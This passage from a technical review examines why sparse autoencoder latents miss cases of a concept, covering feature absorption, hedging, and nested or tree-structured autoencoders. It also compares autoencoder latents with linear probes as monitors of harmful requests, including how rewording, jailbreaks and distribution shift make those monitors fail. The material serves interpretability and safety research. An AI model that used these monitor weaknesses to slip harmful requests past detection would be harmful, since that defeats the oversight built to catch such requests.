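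The paper's "model-induced concepts" are the sets on which the autoencoder's latents fire, so they don't show that Gemma has a concept of "S near the start" and none of "starts with S". A probe on the same activations identified the first letter of held-out tokens with 95.8% accuracy, so the activations distinguish a first letter from a second one. But the probe could do this by adding a direction for "S near the start" and subtracting one for "S in second place". The ablation at "short" is better evidence that Gemma has a concept of "starts with S", because there the probe's direction affected the answer.

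### Whether the letter contains the latent that absorbs it

Zhang and colleagues dispute the usual account, in which the absorbing latent stands for a child of the letter. They used a version of the *SAEBench* criterion that requires another latent to supply at least 40% of the letter's direction while the parent latents are inactive. By this measure, absorption occurred on 22% to 32% of tokens in the sparsest Top-K SAEs with 65,000 latents, but on no more than 7.8% in the ReLU SAEs. They called a latent absorbing if it met this criterion on at least three test tokens, and found 7,067 such latents.

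None of the 7,067 sets lay inside its parent's set, and in 99.99% of cases neither set contained the other. About half of the absorbing latents' tokens didn't start with the letter.

Their main example comes from a Top-K SAE with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40. The parent latent for S misses 682 test tokens that start with S, and 486 of these are cases of absorption. One latent accounts for 306 of those cases. It fires on "stal", "stasis" and "STOR", but only 56% of its tokens start with S. The rest contain "st" somewhere else, as in "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController", so the latent seems to represent the letter sequence "st". Zhang and colleagues read absorption as an overlap between two concepts, "S near the start" and "st anywhere", neither of which contains the other. Where they overlap, the more specific latent fires.

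The finding that no absorbing latent lies inside its parent may follow largely from the definitions. An absorbing latent fires on tokens where the parent doesn't, so part of its set must fall outside the parent's set. The result isn't a tautology, though, because the paper counts a latent as "inside" if at least 70% of its training tokens are in the parent's set. A latent that fires on hundreds of tokens could absorb a handful of them and still count as inside.

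However, a true hierarchy could give the same result. In the proof's toy model, full absorption stops the parent latent from firing on any of the child's cases, so the two latents never fire together. This test would therefore find no hierarchy there, even though we know one exists.

The tokens that don't start with the letter are much better evidence, because a token's spelling doesn't depend on which latents fire. If the absorbing latents were all children of a letter, as the "short" latent is, nearly all of their tokens would start with that letter. Many of these latents instead represent a word together with its translations. One such group is "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor", and the last two contain no L.

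This evidence is also weaker if the parent latent stands for "S near the start", because some of the 44% of the "st" latent's tokens that don't start with S would then fit the parent's concept. For example, "estanding" and "isStatic" both have an S in second place. A fairer test would count how many of the absorbing latent's tokens have activations that extend along the parent's direction, whether or not the parent latent fires. Words like "aime" would presumably still not be counted, so the overlap reading is probably right for many absorbing latents, and the simple hierarchy is right for "short".

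The choice between the two readings makes little difference to the origin of the gap. In both, the letter's direction is present and the SAE lets a more specific latent supply it. The overlap reading matters more for predicting where gaps will appear. The toy model with a leaky hierarchy suggested that a "poison" latent might absorb little of "harmful", but the spelling data weaken this suggestion. Latents still absorbed the letter's direction when half the tokens they fired on didn't start with that letter, and they did so often in sparse Top-K SAEs. However, the toy result concerned a penalty on summed activations, and the ReLU SAEs, which use such a penalty, did show much less absorption.

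### The silent parent's score

A latent in a Top-K autoencoder can be silent either because its score wasn't positive or because K other latents scored higher. Zhang and colleagues checked which was the case on tokens where a more specific latent for part of the letter fired and the parent didn't. At K = 20, the parent's score was positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent.

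So the parent's encoder usually still responds to the letter in the gap, but the other latents outrank it. This supports the dictionary explanation's claim that the direction is present there. However, a random latent is a weak baseline. Comparing against the parent's own score on words without the letter would be a stricter test, since a latent that responds to a letter anywhere near the start might have a positive score on many tokens.

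The parent usually missed the cut by a wide margin. With K at 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900. Such a low rank fits the proof, in which the parent's encoder subtracts the child's direction. But the proof also implies that the parent's and child's encoder rows point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.71 under full absorption, and Zhang and colleagues found them nearly perpendicular. That would count against the proof's mechanism if each parent had only one child. In one of the SAEs, however, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents. If the parent's encoder subtracted 79 perpendicular directions equally, its cosine with each would be only about −0.11, which is close to perpendicular.

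The effect of sparsity is easier to interpret. In the Top-K SAEs with 65,000 latents, at an L0 of 40, the parent latent fired 41% of the time that a more specific latent did. This rose to 91% at an L0 of 160 and 99% at an L0 of 640. Gemma and its activations were the same throughout, so these missed firings can't come from how Gemma represents letters. Raising the L0 also made the parent latents less selective. At an L0 of 640, the parent latent for a typical letter fired on at least half of the tokens of about nine different letters.

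### Misses with other causes

Absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that the letter latents missed across the 36 SAEs. The share depended heavily on the SAE. In the sparser Top-K SAEs with 16,000 or more latents, absorption accounted for 50% to 71% of the letter latents' misses. In the sparsest ReLU SAEs, no latent really represented the letter, and no other latent absorbed the missed tokens. Overall, an SAE's miss rate was only weakly correlated with its absorption rate (0.15).

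Some gaps seem to come from Gemma itself. The latent for B misses Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", and the latent for M misses those formed with a prefix such as "mem-" or "men-". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma encoding the first letter of these words weakly. Even among the verbs the probe classified correctly, only 1 of the 84 missed B verbs and 6 of the 243 missed M verbs were cases of absorption.

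The same pattern appears more broadly. In the 55% of combinations where the latent's set was much larger than the letter's, the latent typically missed only about 3% of the letter's tokens. The probe was right on 97% of the tokens where the latent fired, but on only 36% of those it missed. A supervised probe and an unsupervised SAE are very different tools, so when both fail on the same words, the most likely cause is the activations they share. This is a small example of the mixed case. The model has a direction for a first letter, but some words that start with that letter extend only weakly along it.

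Gemma may instead represent the first letter of these verbs along a different direction that the probe didn't learn. Training a separate probe on Indonesian words alone and comparing its direction with the original probe's would help decide between the two explanations.

### From first letters to harm

The spelling experiments show that the dictionary explanation is true of some gaps in a real model but not all of them, even for a concept as simple as a first letter. It is uncertain how far this applies to harm.

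The most obvious difficulty in extending these experiments to values is labeling. Sorting the missed tokens into absorption and weak encoding required a correct answer for every token. Zhang and colleagues found that they could measure absorption almost as well without a probe (the two measures correlated at 0.975), but they still needed to know which tokens belonged to the letter. If a harm latent does not activate on a request about avoiding tax and a harm probe gives the request a middling score, researchers may disagree about whether the latent missed anything.

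The task also favours using the general concept, because every prompt asks for a first letter and Gemma has to give the same answer for "short", "stasis" and "snake". Refusing to help with poisoning and forgery doesn't require the model to put them on one scale, because separate judgements could lead to the same refusal.

Information about a word's first letter stays at a known token until about layer 18, which made the ablations easy to interpret. Whether a request is harmful can depend on a whole sentence, and a single word near the end can reverse the answer, so it is harder to know which token to examine.

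An SAE may not preserve hierarchies of meaning as people would draw them. Zhang and colleagues also tested word lists such as weekdays and months, which belong to the wider group "time". For 60% of the list-group pairs, the list's latent was neither the same as the group's latent nor contained in it. When they replaced the list with a random subset of the group, this happened only 13% of the time. "Poisoning" and "harm" have much less definite boundaries than weekdays, so an SAE's latents could easily divide them in ways no one would think to check.

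## Changing the autoencoder while the model stays fixed

Researchers can train many SAEs on the same layer of the same model. The SAEs all receive the same activations, so if a latent has a gap in one SAE and its counterpart in another doesn't, the difference must come from the SAEs. A gap that appears in every SAE could come from the model or from a flaw that all the SAEs share.

### Width and sparsity

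In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of increasing size on a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent just for "Lily" fired instead. Both SAEs were trained on the same model, so the matching latent's failure to fire on "Lily" can't mean that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

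The same thing happens at a much larger scale. Chanin and colleagues had found more absorption in wider and sparser Gemma Scope SAEs, and *SAEBench* extends the result on width to SAEs with a million latents, in three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Absorption got worse as the SAEs got wider, even though their reconstructions improved and their individual latents became easier to explain. The proof for nested features suggests that this happens because absorption doesn't reduce accuracy and each added latent is another possible child.

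Raising L0 reduces absorption, but the spelling experiments showed that it also makes latents less selective. Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in Gemma's first 13 layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones.

### Seven designs on the same activations

*SAEBench* compares over 200 SAEs across seven designs, all trained on the same data in the same order. They have 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption scores, and Matryoshka SAEs, which contain several dictionaries of different sizes, had the best. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs.

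The poor result for ReLU SAEs seems to contradict the geometric study of first letters, which found much less absorption in ReLU SAEs than in sparse Top-K ones. The likely explanation is that the two studies count different things. The geometric study counted absorption only when another latent supplied at least 40% of the letter's direction. With the default settings in *SAEBench*, any latent outside the letter's main ones counts as absorbing if it adds anything along that direction. An SAE that spreads a letter thinly over hundreds of latents therefore gets a bad score, even if no specific latent has taken over any of the letter's words. So the score measures how much of a concept lies outside its main latents, which is broader than absorption as the proof describes it.

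The absorption results on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, showed a substantially different pattern. *SAEBench* attributes this to small models' weaker representations of concepts such as spelling. If that's right, the model affects these scores, and a ranking of autoencoder designs on one model may not hold on another.

### Nested dictionaries

In the Matryoshka SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, the smallest dictionary is the first 2,048 latents, the next is the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors of all five dictionaries (plus a small term that keeps latents from going permanently silent):

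L = Σ_m ‖a − â_m‖²

Here â_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct every activation using only its own latents, so these tend to be general, while later latents can specialise.

The parent feature f1 and child feature f2 from the earlier proof show why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent latent, and the child latent has absorbed a share δ of the parent. When both features are present, the parent latent supplies (1 − δ)f1. The full SAE still reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the smallest dictionary misses δf1 + f2. Its squared error is 1 + δ², so absorption now increases the loss.

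Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption on Gemma with Matryoshka SAEs than with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, a version of Top-K that lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

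Since Gemma didn't change, about nine-tenths of the BatchTopK SAE's absorption on this test depended on the training objective. The remaining 0.05 could reflect how Gemma represents some words, or it could be absorption that the nested loss didn't prevent.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that Matryoshka SAEs are not guaranteed to learn the same useful latents in another training run or at another sparsity level. A general harm latent that appeared in only one run would be a poor basis for claims about the model.

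Protecting the parent may also make it easier to lose the children. *HiPACE* gives a threshold above which an SAE keeps only the direction that the children share, and this threshold is lower for a Matryoshka SAE. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the smallest dictionary already holds the parent, the threshold is α², where α measures how distinctive each child is. With two children and α² = 0.25, the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

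### Feature hedging

Even with no absorption, the smallest dictionary in the example above has an error of 1, because it has no latent for f2. It can reduce this error by mixing some of f2 into the parent latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this effect and demonstrated it in an SAE with only one latent.

In the experiment, the parent was present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always together with the parent. The SAE's single latent became a mixture of the two. Its cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder.

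A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Ignore the bias terms, and let one unit vector, cos θ f1 + sin θ f2, serve as both encoder and decoder. The expected squared error is then smallest when

tan 2θ = 2p11 / p10

with p11 = 0.05 (both features present) and p10 = 0.20 (parent alone), as in the earlier proof. This gives θ ≈ 13°, so the latent contains about 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. The expected error is 0.038, compared with 0.050 for a latent that represents only the parent. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the child never appears alone and the mixed latent fires no more often than a pure one would.

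Hedging and absorption differ in almost every respect:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| **Part of the loss responsible** | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| **When it occurs** | One feature implies another, and both have latents | Features are correlated, and one of them has no latent |
| **Effect on the parent latent** | It stops firing on some cases | Its direction includes part of another feature |
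| **Effect of a wider SAE** | Worse | Better |

A hedged harm latent might have no gaps and still be a bad target for editing. If it contained some of the "poison" direction, it could activate weakly on a toxicology lecture, and steering with it would add some "poison" to the activations along with "harmful".

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 new latents and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had partly represented a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder vector should lose some of that feature's direction. Absorption shouldn't cause this, because it changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder. They found hedging at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much more of it at 4,096 and below.

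They also added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to stylesheet files in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets and other files. Before the addition, it had apparently encoded part of "stylesheet" as well as its own meaning.

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues therefore weighted each dictionary's error separately in the loss, with lower weights for smaller dictionaries. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the right weights can make the two effects roughly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave a nearly perfect result.

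On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five dictionaries and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAE did better than ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including one of whether ablating one concept's latents leaves probes for other concepts intact, and absorption stayed low. Higher weights did better on a similar test of removing unwanted correlations, and Chanin and colleagues couldn't explain the discrepancy. They also show that no single weight can always balance every parent and child. The contents of a general latent therefore depend partly on the weight the researcher chooses.

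### Trees, matching pursuit and changes to training

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Each latent below the top level has one assigned parent, and it can fire only if that parent fires:

f*_child = f_child if f*_parent > 0, and 0 otherwise

The loss also requires each level, together with the levels above it, to rebuild the activation. During training, the method periodically moves latents that never fire to parents that need more children.

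In layer 5 of GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents had roughly as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and less than Top-K SAEs. They also reconstructed the activations better than either. Part of the reason for the low absorption is that a child latent can be active only when its parent is, so it can't replace the parent on an input. But this rule applies only to assigned pairs, so a "poison" latent whose parent was "chemistry" could still absorb cases from a "harmful request" latent elsewhere in the tree.

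A hierarchical design doesn't always reduce absorption. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE that uses matching pursuit, which picks the decoder vector closest to the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what is left. Cao and colleagues found that this SAE had more absorption than an ordinary Top-K SAE. This is perhaps unsurprising, because if the dictionary has a vector for "short" that includes "starts with S", that vector will fit the activation at "short" best, and subtracting it will leave little of the S direction for another latent to supply.

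Other researchers keep the autoencoder's usual structure and change how it is trained. *C2R* (2026) attributes absorption to sparsity objectives that treat each input separately. It adds a term that rewards choosing latents consistently across a batch of inputs, and reports less absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text, and this consistently reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The result agrees with the toy experiments, where absorption appeared only when one feature depended on another.

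### What each design assumes about concepts

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design assumes that concepts have a certain geometry and misses those that don't fit. The argument starts from the region of activation space in which a latent fires. In a ReLU SAE, this region has a flat boundary, so a latent can match only concepts that such a boundary separates from everything else, as described above. Top-K latents compete with each other, which gives their regions more flexible shapes, but concepts must differ in angle for the latents to separate them. Top-K also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions.

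The tests used artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU SAEs had a latent that matched a linearly separable cluster perfectly, with an F1 of 1, but their F1 never rose above 0.5 for a cluster that was not linearly separable. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. The Top-K SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than that cluster's number of dimensions.

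Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to a stored point. It matched both two-dimensional clusters perfectly. It also did well on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and on a vision model.

This is another possible cause of gaps that remain when the SAE design changes. A model might have a single concept of harm that occupies a region with several dimensions. ReLU, Top-K and Matryoshka SAEs could all split that region into pieces, and a linear probe might also miss part of it. The concept wouldn't have a single direction, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the model has only separate concepts of poisoning, fraud and threats. Hindupur and colleagues, citing other researchers' work, mention refusal as a safety-related feature with several dimensions.

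The SpaDE experiments don't directly test absorption, because they use only concepts that exclude one another. Absorption involves concepts that occur together, as poisoning and harm do by definition. SpaDE can also produce overly specialised latents when it is too sparse, so it may not keep a general harm latent intact.

### Finding a hierarchy or imposing one

The same argument applies to hierarchical SAEs. A Tree SAE assumes that each concept has at most one parent, but "poisoning" could belong under "harm", "chemistry" or "crime fiction". Training will produce a tree whether or not the model organises its concepts that way.

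Cao and colleagues found evidence that the parent-child pairs can be spurious. In one of their Tree SAEs, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" fired whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did, but it fired only weakly on the political words. The usual test requires only that the parent fire whenever the child does, so it would count the political latent as a child of the time latent.

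They therefore added a second test. They trained a probe to predict when the child latent fires, then checked whether both decoder vectors align with the probe's direction. Tree SAEs had many more pairs that passed both tests than the other designs. However, the probe's labels come from the SAE's own latent, so a pair can pass even if the model doesn't use the parent concept.

Hedging could create a parent feature that the model lacks. In another one-latent experiment by Chanin and colleagues, neither feature implied the other, but they were correlated: the second was present in 20% of inputs that contained the first and 10% of those that didn't. With a weak sparsity penalty, the latent still mixed the two. Similarly, the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE might combine separate directions for weapons and threats because they tend to appear in the same texts. The result would look like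 a general harm latent with no gaps, and a researcher could easily mistake it for proof that the model has a general concept of harm.

This isn't a serious worry for first letters, because the probes and the ablation at "short" had already shown that Gemma uses a general direction. A Matryoshka SAE that restores a complete "starts with S" latent is recovering that direction. A complete latent for harm would need similar evidence from other methods.

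### Letters, professions and dangerous biology

None of the comparisons in *SAEBench*, or by Bussmann, Cao, Hindupur and their colleagues, measures absorption in harm or any other moral concept. The absorption scores for language models are based on the first letters of words. Other tests in *SAEBench* use professions, product reviews, languages and news topics.

The closest test measures unlearning by trying to remove dangerous biological knowledge from Gemma. It picks latents that fire often on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia text, then sets them to negative values whenever they fire. With a good SAE, this lowers the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology but not on subjects such as geography. But the test measures the model's knowledge of biology. A model could lose that knowledge and still classify requests for bioweapons as harmful, or keep it and have no concept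 of harm.

Another limitation is that GPT-2, Pythia and the base version of Gemma-2-2B were not trained to refuse harmful requests, so they may represent harm differently from a chat model. A more informative experiment would train ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on the same chat model and collect the harmful requests that activate only the Matryoshka SAE's harm latent. A dense direction computed from other kinds of harm could then show whether those requests share a harm component in the residual stream or whether the Matryoshka latent merely merged several separate directions.

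## Probes for harmful intent compared with autoencoder latents

In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE latents with an ordinary linear probe as detectors of harmful requests, including requests unlike those in the training data.

### The Google DeepMind study

The probes read activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as having harmful intent if the user asked for something harmful, even if a jailbreak (text added to get around a model's safety training) made the model comply.

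For training, Smith and colleagues used harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the two kinds harder to tell apart, they used jailbreaks to make some harmful requests look less harmful, and they put harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it.

The out-of-distribution test used other sources, including AdvBench (another set of harmful requests) and a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse because they look toxic. It also used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set had 1,014, and the out-of-distribution set had 3,850.

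A detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The dense probe's AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on out-of-distribution prompts.

Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data, although the best one sometimes came close to the dense probe out of distribution. Probes using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same sort, but they transferred less well than the dense probe. Smith and colleagues had expected them to transfer better, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

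The SAEs may have done worse than the dense probe because they were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts rather than on real chats. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chat data alone did no better, and adding the probing prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. The mismatch in training data therefore explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

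The SAEs did help clean the data. One of the latents that best separated the two training sets seemed to detect question marks, and only the Alpaca prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe would presumably have learned these differences too and transferred less well.

The latents' poor results may mean that harmful intent is not built from a few of the model's basic concepts, or that the SAE learned those concepts badly, for example through absorption. Smith and colleagues add two further explanations. The SAE's dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, so the probe has to approximate them with others. Or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal, which would remove the expected advantage of using few latents.

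They guess that the cause is a mixture of these. They also say it would be surprising for a linear probe to generalise so well if harmful intent were only a fuzzy human category.

### Absorption and omission

Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This helps distinguish absorption from omission, in which the SAE leaves out part of the activation.

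Suppose a probe reads the reconstruction â along a direction w. If d_i is the decoder vector of latent i, the reading is

w·â = w·b_dec + Σ f_i (w·d_i)

A probe on the reconstruction is therefore a weighted sum of all the latents. Absorption can leave the reconstruction intact, so it can ruin a probe that uses only the "harmful request" latent without affecting a probe on the full reconstruction. Omission changes the full probe's reading by w·(a − â), the part of the reconstruction error that lies along w.

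On familiar prompts, probes on the reconstructions scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the raw activations. Out of distribution, they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned ones. These SAEs had evidently discarded information that helps to recognise harm in unfamiliar prompts, which is a different failure from absorption.

The separation isn't perfect, because absorption caused reconstruction errors in the toy models when a child feature could appear without its parent. A "poison" latent that had absorbed part of the "harmful" direction would wrongly add it to the reconstruction of a toxicology question. The out-of-distribution prompts included many harmless requests that look harmful, so errors like this could account for some of the loss. Measuring the loss on those prompts alone would help show whether they do.

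The remaining difference, between a probe on the full reconstruction and one on a few latents, shows how widely the SAE spreads the information. Absorption could cause that spread, but so could ordinary feature splitting or a model with many separate concepts of harm, and the study can't distinguish between these causes.

### Other comparisons of probes and latents

The result also holds for tasks unrelated to harm. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on 113 classification tasks, from identifying front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. To test whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would help, they picked the best method for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data.

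With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

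In one of those tasks, a latent labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French for "living room" at all. Removing latents that looked irrelevant recovered only a little of the lost performance, so accidental patterns in the training data weren't the main problem. But this doesn't establish absorption, which would require showing that the French sentences contain a direction shared across languages and that another latent supplies it.

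Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found that the newer ones performed only slightly better, by a margin that was not statistically significant. Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption of first letters, so if absorption were the main obstacle to probing with latents, one might expect a larger improvement.

OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) obtained a result more favourable to autoencoder latents in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They tested detectors for harassment and violence on a version of GPT-4o. They took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the passage, then trained a probe on the 1,000 latents whose values differed most between the classes. This probe beat a dense probe on the last token. For harassment, even ten latents were competitive when training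 data was plentiful.

SAE probes may owe part of their advantage to reading the whole passage. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking each latent's maximum across tokens raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they let the dense probes combine tokens too. Smith and colleagues saw little benefit from combining tokens, perhaps because Gemma gathers information about harm at the marker that ends the user's turn. Tillman and Mossing also found that SAE probes sometimes generalised worse than dense ones, most clearly from English to other languages. They trained separate detectors for harassment and violence, so their results don't show whether the two share a direction.

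### Latents that shift when a prompt is reworded

A harm detector built from latents also has to work when the same request is presented differently. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) studied which latents change when a request is given an irrelevant sentence, a different format or small edits. They looked for latents that changed a lot and usually in the same direction across several variants, then checked whether the changes recurred on new variants.

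In all 27 SAEs tested, from eight language models, added context and formatting caused larger recurring changes than small edits to words or punctuation. To see whether this affects safety judgements, the researchers trained linear harm classifiers on the latents of two SAEs, one for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B, then froze the classifiers and changed the prompts. AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every type of change, but 4.2% to 9.5% of the decisions changed.

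AUROC can stay high despite such failures because it measures only ranking, while a working detector needs a fixed threshold. A modest shift in scores can move some prompts across the threshold even if most harmful prompts still rank above most harmless ones.

About 20 latents per prompt accounted for much of the shift. When Mei and Ma reset those latents to their original values inside the classifier, about 72% of the errors disappeared. So an irrelevant sentence can raise or lower a harm latent's activation, and a gap found with one phrasing may not exist with another. But the classifiers took only latents as input. Running a dense probe on the same variants would show whether the instability comes from the SAE or is already in the residual stream.

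### Sixteen kinds of harm and no general concept

A probe can score well by adding separate directions together, so the dense probe's AUROC of 0.999 does not establish that Gemma has a single direction for harmful intent.

A hypothetical model has a separate direction, u₁ to u₁₆, for each of 16 harmful concepts, such as poisoning, fraud and harassment. The directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and only they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A poisoning request has an activation of 1 along the poisoning direction and 0 along the other 15, while a harmless request has 0 along all 16.

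A probe can use their normalised sum:

w = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₆) / 4

The sum has length √16 = 4, so dividing by 4 gives w a length of one. Every harmful request has a projection of 0.25 on w, and every harmless request has a projection of 0. If random variation along w has a standard deviation of 0.05, the probe detects harmful requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.9998, even though the model has no general concept of harm.

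Leaving one of the 16 kinds of harm out of the probe's training data can show whether the kinds share a direction. Suppose we train the probe on the other 15 kinds by difference in means. If there is no shared direction, the probe's vector is the sum of those 15 directions divided by √15, and it is perpendicular to the sixteenth. Requests of the held-out kind then have a projection of 0 onto the probe's vector, the same as harmless requests.

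Suppose every harmful request also has a component of 1 along a shared harm direction h, perpendicular to all the specific ones. The difference in means is then h plus one fifteenth of each training direction, and this vector has length √(1 + 1/15) ≈ 1.03. The held-out request shares only h with this vector, so its projection is 1/1.03, or about 0.97.

| | Kinds in training | Held-out kind | Harmless requests |
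|---|---|---|---|
| **No shared direction** | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shared direction as strong as each specific one** | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0 |

Real models could lie between these cases. If every pair of kinds has a cosine similarity of ρ, the held-out kind's projection is 15ρ/(1 + 14ρ) times that of the training kinds, or 0.625 at ρ = 0.1. Even a weak shared component can therefore let a probe recognise an unseen kind, because averaging over many kinds reinforces what they have in common. Success on the test shows that the kinds share something, but not that the shared part is strong or that the model acts on it.

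The held-out kind of prompt has to differ from the kinds in the training data, and the harmless prompts need to match the harmful ones in topic and phrasing. Otherwise, the shared direction might represent a style of asking rather than harmful intent.

### Harm probes on unseen data

The out-of-distribution test in the DeepMind study used new jailbreaks and prompt sources but didn't deliberately include new kinds of harm, so a probe that had learned a sum of directions for specific kinds of harm could have passed.

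*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports even broader success. It fitted directions on AdvBench and tested them on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. The average AUROC across 12 models was between 0.96 and 0.98, even when the harmless prompts contained alarming words. However, the same limitation applies. These collections cover many of the same kinds of harm, so success on a new one doesn't require a general concept.

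In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes with more than 98% accuracy on data like their training set failed badly on new datasets. A probe trained on one set of forbidden questions and tested on HarmBench identified none of the harmful requests with Gemma 3 27B and 7.5% with Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests while keeping the phrasing, so that instructions for making a bomb became instructions for making bread. The probes still classified most of these harmless versions as malicious. When they also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. A simple classifier that only counted words did about as well as the probes on familiar data. The models themselves classified more than 96% of the original prompts correctly when asked directly.

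These results show that the probes relied on phrasing, but not that the models lack a harm direction. Nothing in the training data penalized relying on phrasing, whereas Smith and colleagues included harmful text inside harmless tasks and cleaned up the formatting. The measures also differ. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply when all the scores shift, even if the scores still rank the examples well.

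*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) comes closer to the held-out test. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmless questions with harmful ones that use the same alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups and tested each probe on a group left out of its training data. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 across four base models (models without chat training), compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text.

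The probes clearly relied on more than words. But the groups are types of alarming wording, such as figurative language and words with two meanings, so the same kind of harm can appear in several groups.

On a second benchmark, the probes' AUROC fell to 0.67–0.84, while the text classifier scored 0.64. The probes also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. This would fit the mixed case, in which a model has a general concept that includes some things people consider harmless.

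The thresholds also transferred poorly. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in the second benchmark. This makes it more plausible that shifted scores explain part of the collapse Wang and colleagues found.

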